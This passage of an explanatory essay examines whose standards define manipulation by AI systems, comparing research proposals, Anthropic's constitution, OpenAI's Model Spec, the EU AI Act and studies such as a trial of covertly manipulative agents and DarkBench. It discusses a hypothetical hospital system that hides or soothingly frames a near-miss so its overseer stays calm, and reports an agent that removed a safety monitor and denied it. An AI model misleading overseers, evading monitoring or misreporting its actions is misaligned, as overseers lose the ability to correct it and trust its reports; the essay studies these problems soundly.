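These definitions still require knowledge of Ruth's values. Deciding whether she is vigilant requires knowing whether letting the system continue is worse *for her* than shutting it down, and caution depends on her values as well. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and like Armstrong they point out that an AI with access to a person's true values would need her instructions much less. They suggest partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or training the AI to explain the plan's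 consequences in detail. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires the AI to ensure vigilance with probability 1.

### Later proposals

Nayebi criticises Carey and Everitt's approach for relying on explicit knowledge of human values, and tries to do without that knowledge. Nayebi's design gives the assistant five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task well. Doing the task well has the lowest priority, and the weights ensure that doing it better can't make up for a lie.

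Suppose the hospital's system tells Ruth only that 97 per cent of orders passed, waits for her approval and leaves the off switch working. It gets full marks for deference, switch access and truth, even if its choice of figure misleads her. Its impact score might be lower, since that score penalises actions that change the prospects of a range of other goals. But Nayebi leaves the choice of those goals open, and to include the goal that Ruth should be properly worried, someone would have to know how worried she should be. Nayebi also proves that people benefit from an assistant that follows this scheme, but the proof assumes that the overseer is vigilant, and a system that successfully misled Ruth would make that assumption false.

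*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) deals with AI systems that may change what people value. It calls a way of acting *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to have. Unlike non-obstruction, this test applies all of those values to the same course of events. Suppose Ruth counts a failure as a loss of 20, but might come to count it as a loss of 60. If she deploys the system when its failure rate is 3 per cent, each use is worth 0.4 by her current values, but −0.8 by the values she might come to have. Deployment therefore fails the test, even if she chose it freely and knew all the facts.

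This protects Ruth from a system that changes her values and then uses her new values to justify the change. But the test is so strict that doing nothing may be the only option that passes, as happens in some of the paper's examples. The analysis also assumes complete knowledge of the values people might come to have and how those values change. Even with this knowledge, someone has to choose between a conservative rule that favours inaction and a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

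"Doing nothing" has no clear meaning for a system that has to report to its overseers. If it means saying nothing, the test compares every report with a silence that may itself be manipulative. If it means the hospital never had the system, Ruth would be ordering by hand, with no failure rate to worry about, so the comparison can't show which facts about the system she ought to hear.

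## Which reading do published rules and tests for AI systems use?

AI companies and legislators have written rules against manipulation by AI systems. None of the rules below specifies whose ideals count, so readers must infer this from each rule's conditions.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. The document lists sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments as legitimate ways to influence people. It also allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions or self-interest, but only when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

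That condition is close to Noggle's ideals for emotions. Whether an appeal is accurate depends on the facts, so the accuracy requirement fits the objective reading. The relevance requirement leaves open who decides what is relevant, and in practice Claude has to use its own judgement.

Claude also mustn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This rule forbids a kind of technique, whichever way the technique pushes someone. Suppose a man is terrified of a harmless spider and knows his terror is absurd. An influencer who used one of his biases to calm him would move him towards the ideal on all three readings but still break the rule.

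Anthropic adds a rule of thumb for unclear cases. If Claude wouldn't feel comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset to find out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. The first condition depends on the influencer's attitude to its own conduct, and the second on the target's standards as Claude predicts them.

Combining the two helps. The hospital's ordering system left a near-miss out of its report because it cares more about full shelves than about patients. It might be comfortable telling Ruth what it left out and why, but if it knows her at all, it should expect her to be upset, and that is enough to flag the omission. The rule of thumb also catches the camping trip, which all three readings miss. The husband would probably not want to tell his wife that he asked the children so that she couldn't refuse, and she would probably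 be annoyed to hear it.

The rule of thumb can also raise false alarms. The party loyalist would be furious to learn that his sister had planned to show him the bank records. But the rule gives only a warning sign, so Claude could notice the loyalist's likely anger and still decide that showing him the records was honest.

Neither half helps much when the influence has already changed the target's standards. After a year of monthly discussions with the system, Ruth is happy with how it has changed her mind. If the system rates its own advice as good, it has no reason to hide its influence.

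Other parts of the constitution refer to the user's interests and considered judgement. A business that builds a product on Claude may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency. This resembles Barnhill's condition about interests. Claude should also avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection, which is an idealised version of the target's reading. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", but they offer no formula for cases where a user and Claude disagree about her interests.

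The rules above concern people in general, or users. The constitution has a separate rule for oversight, under which Claude must not actively undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems". Claude should follow this rule even if its own values are flawed or it is confident that it is right. The constitution's list of safe behaviours includes not deceiving or manipulating Claude's principals, the people whose instructions it should give weight to. Principals include ordinary users as well as Anthropic, and the list doesn't define manipulation differently for principals.

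The oversight rule gives Claude's own opinion less weight than the influencer's reading would, because Claude may not undermine its overseers' check on it even if it sincerely thinks they should worry less. But the constitution relies largely on Claude's judgement to decide when reassuring them undermines that check.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company's models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values in the 29 October 2026 version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

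The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "red lines", principles the company promises to uphold wherever its models are in use. One is that it won't let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the red lines haven't changed. The red line on manipulation covers what people do with the models and doesn't define the term, so it fits any of the three readings.

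The guidance on intent is more informative. OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", but it also doesn't want GPT to take every request at face value. GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, consequences she has overlooked, or a chance to think more carefully. For example, if she is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that she may regret it.

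These conditions resemble the ones in Tarsney's standard, but OpenAI doesn't use them to define manipulation. Under the Model Spec, GPT's guess about what a person would endorse only gives it a reason to raise a point, and the actual person still decides. The Model Spec therefore uses the target's reading, with modest idealisation.

One of the Spec's examples involves a user whose ideals conflict. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. The model breaks the guidance if it places the order without comment, which ignores the earlier request, or if it flatly refuses, which gives that request too much weight. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

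This is a sensible way to decide which moment's ideals count. It works because the user remembers both wishes, nobody has tampered with either, and little is at stake. It would help less with Karen, whose husband has spent years changing what she would answer. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

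The honesty value relies on a different standard, under which the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model that passes on an error in good faith hasn't been untruthful about what it knows, so this part follows Noggle's parallel with lying. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. "Objectively" here seems to mean even-handedly, and an even-handed model can still give someone the wrong idea of how dangerous a river is.

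The values can therefore conflict over the party loyalist. Respect for his choices is a reason not to press the bank records on him if he says he would rather not hear anything against his leader. But when he asks whether the leader took bribes, honesty requires a truthful answer, even if he would prefer a comforting one. Here the mixture gives better results than the target's reading alone.

OpenAI's Model Spec also includes a limited duty of disclosure. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should answer fully and accurately when a user asks how it used context such as memories of earlier conversations. This resembles Christiano's proposal to ask an AI what it is trying to achieve, but the duty covers what went into an answer, not its intended effect on the user.

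OpenAI added a separate principle on how GPT must treat its overseers, which developers and users can't override. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. It must not, directly or indirectly, hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring. It must also treat its own judgement as fallible, even when it is confident, and not put that judgement above the legitimate decisions of the people in charge.

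The ban on falsifying information is clear enough, but the ban on hiding relevant information leaves open who decides what is relevant. The hospital's system treated the near-miss as irrelevant. The clause about fallibility doesn't settle who decides, though it gives the system a reason to report things it treats as minor but Ruth might not.

The principle also does not clearly prohibit influence that hides nothing. The system could include the near-miss in its report but describe it so soothingly that Ruth stops worrying. This would violate the principle only if it counted as an indirect way of obstructing correction. OpenAI extends its guidance on reflection to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself, but that guidance covers how to interpret what they want, not how calm or worried a report may leave them.

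### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies and others from selling, deploying or using an AI system that manipulates people in a harmful way. The prohibition applies only if several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
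- As a result, someone takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Intention matters less than the word "purposefully" suggests. The second condition covers unintended effects, and a recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds that the significant harm need not be intended either. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission accepts that the prohibition can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending this. That would remove the need to find an intention in Graff's example of Alice, though her feed would probably still be legal because two concert tickets are unlikely to count as a significant harm.

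Most of the standard is objective. The test of whether someone has become less able to make an informed decision is much like Hanna's question about deliberation. Regulators and courts also judge whether there is significant harm, and an influencer can't escape the prohibition just by believing in the message. The third condition compares the person's decision with the one she would otherwise have made, as Harms's stopgap compares her values with those she would otherwise have had. This comparison shows whether the technique changed her decision, and the harm condition separates bad changes from good ones.

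Because every condition has to hold, mixing them makes the rule narrower. Gillian Brock's sincere advertiser may well impair his viewers' deliberation about cars, but a disappointing car will rarely do them significant harm. Under the same recital, ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't in itself harmful manipulation. That seems reasonable for a law that carries heavy fines, but it leaves much of what people call manipulation legal.

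The article protects any "person", so its wording doesn't exclude someone like Ruth. But it applies to the businesses and people who supply or use AI systems, and it has no special provision for influence over those who can shut a system down. The Act covers oversight separately in Article 14, which will require high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and stop them. Article 14 doesn't mention manipulation.

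| Clause | Whom it protects | Whose ideals it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution: appeals to emotion must be accurate and relevant | Anyone Claude talks to | Objective for accuracy, unsettled for relevance |
| Constitution: no exploiting of weaknesses or biases | Anyone Claude talks to | Nobody's, since it bans a technique |
| Constitution: Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing the influence | Anyone Claude talks to | The influencer's |
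| Constitution: the person would be upset to find out | Anyone Claude talks to | The target's, as Claude predicts them |
| Model Spec: red line on manipulation | People affected by others' use of the models | Unsettled |
| Model Spec: help with reflection | Mainly users | The target's, slightly idealised |
| Model Spec: no hiding or falsifying of relevant information | Overseers | Objective for falsehood, unsettled for relevance |
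| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Any person | Mostly objective |

### Who decides what a bad outcome is?

Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation also have to choose a standard, so that they know what to count. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. The participants faced decisions about money, such as purchases, and about emotional matters, such as conflicts with other people. They rated their options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. A neutral agent tried to benefit them, a second had instructions to influence them covertly towards a hidden objective, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of psychological tactics.

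In the decisions about money, 62.3 per cent of those who talked to the second agent shifted towards harmful options, compared with 35.8 per cent of those who talked to the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. The third agent's explicit tactics made no clear difference compared with the second agent, as 59.6 per cent shifted in the decisions about money and 41.5 per cent in the emotional ones.

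The bad outcome was a shift towards an option the researchers had classed as harmful. This is an objective standard with the researchers as judges. The participants' ratings showed how far they had moved, but didn't determine which direction was bad. A participant who valued something the researchers hadn't thought of could count as harmed by a choice that suited her.

The trial also avoids the hardest problem with the influencer's reading, which is finding out what the influencer is trying to do, because the researchers wrote the agents' instructions. Nobody has that advantage with a system whose aims came from its training. In the decisions about money, more than a third of the neutral agent's group moved towards harmful options. If a bad shift were enough for manipulation, whatever the agent's instructions, that agent would have manipulated these people while trying to help them.

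*DarkBench*, by Kran and colleagues (2025), tests what models write and has no human targets. Its 660 prompts are designed to bring out six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, attempts to keep users talking, and "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a user's text when asked only to rephrase or summarise it. The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models and used other language models to label the answers. They found at least one of these behaviours in 48 per cent of cases on average. Sneaking was the most common, at 79 per cent, and flattery the least, at 13 per cent.

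Here the researchers decided in advance which behaviours were bad, and labelling models identified the answers that showed them. This is close to an objective standard for sneaking, because one can compare the two texts. A friendly answer that encourages a lonely user to go on talking is harder to classify. It might be bad for him, or it might be what he wants on reflection, and the test doesn't include his view. Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages are less applicable to current systems than the methods are.

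A company can also test a model against its own rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. In such a test, the company's document defines what counts as a bad answer. Where it doesn't specify whose view of relevance counts, whoever writes or grades the test has to decide.

Neither *DarkBench* nor the trial by Sabour and colleagues included anyone who, like Ruth, had the authority to stop the system talking to them. In a test of that situation, plain falsehood would be the easiest thing to check. In October 2026, as Constantin reports, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Investigators can check such a denial against the system's logs, but the logs won't show whether a truthful report left an overseer too calm. To score that, testers would first have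 to decide how worried she should have been, or ask her.
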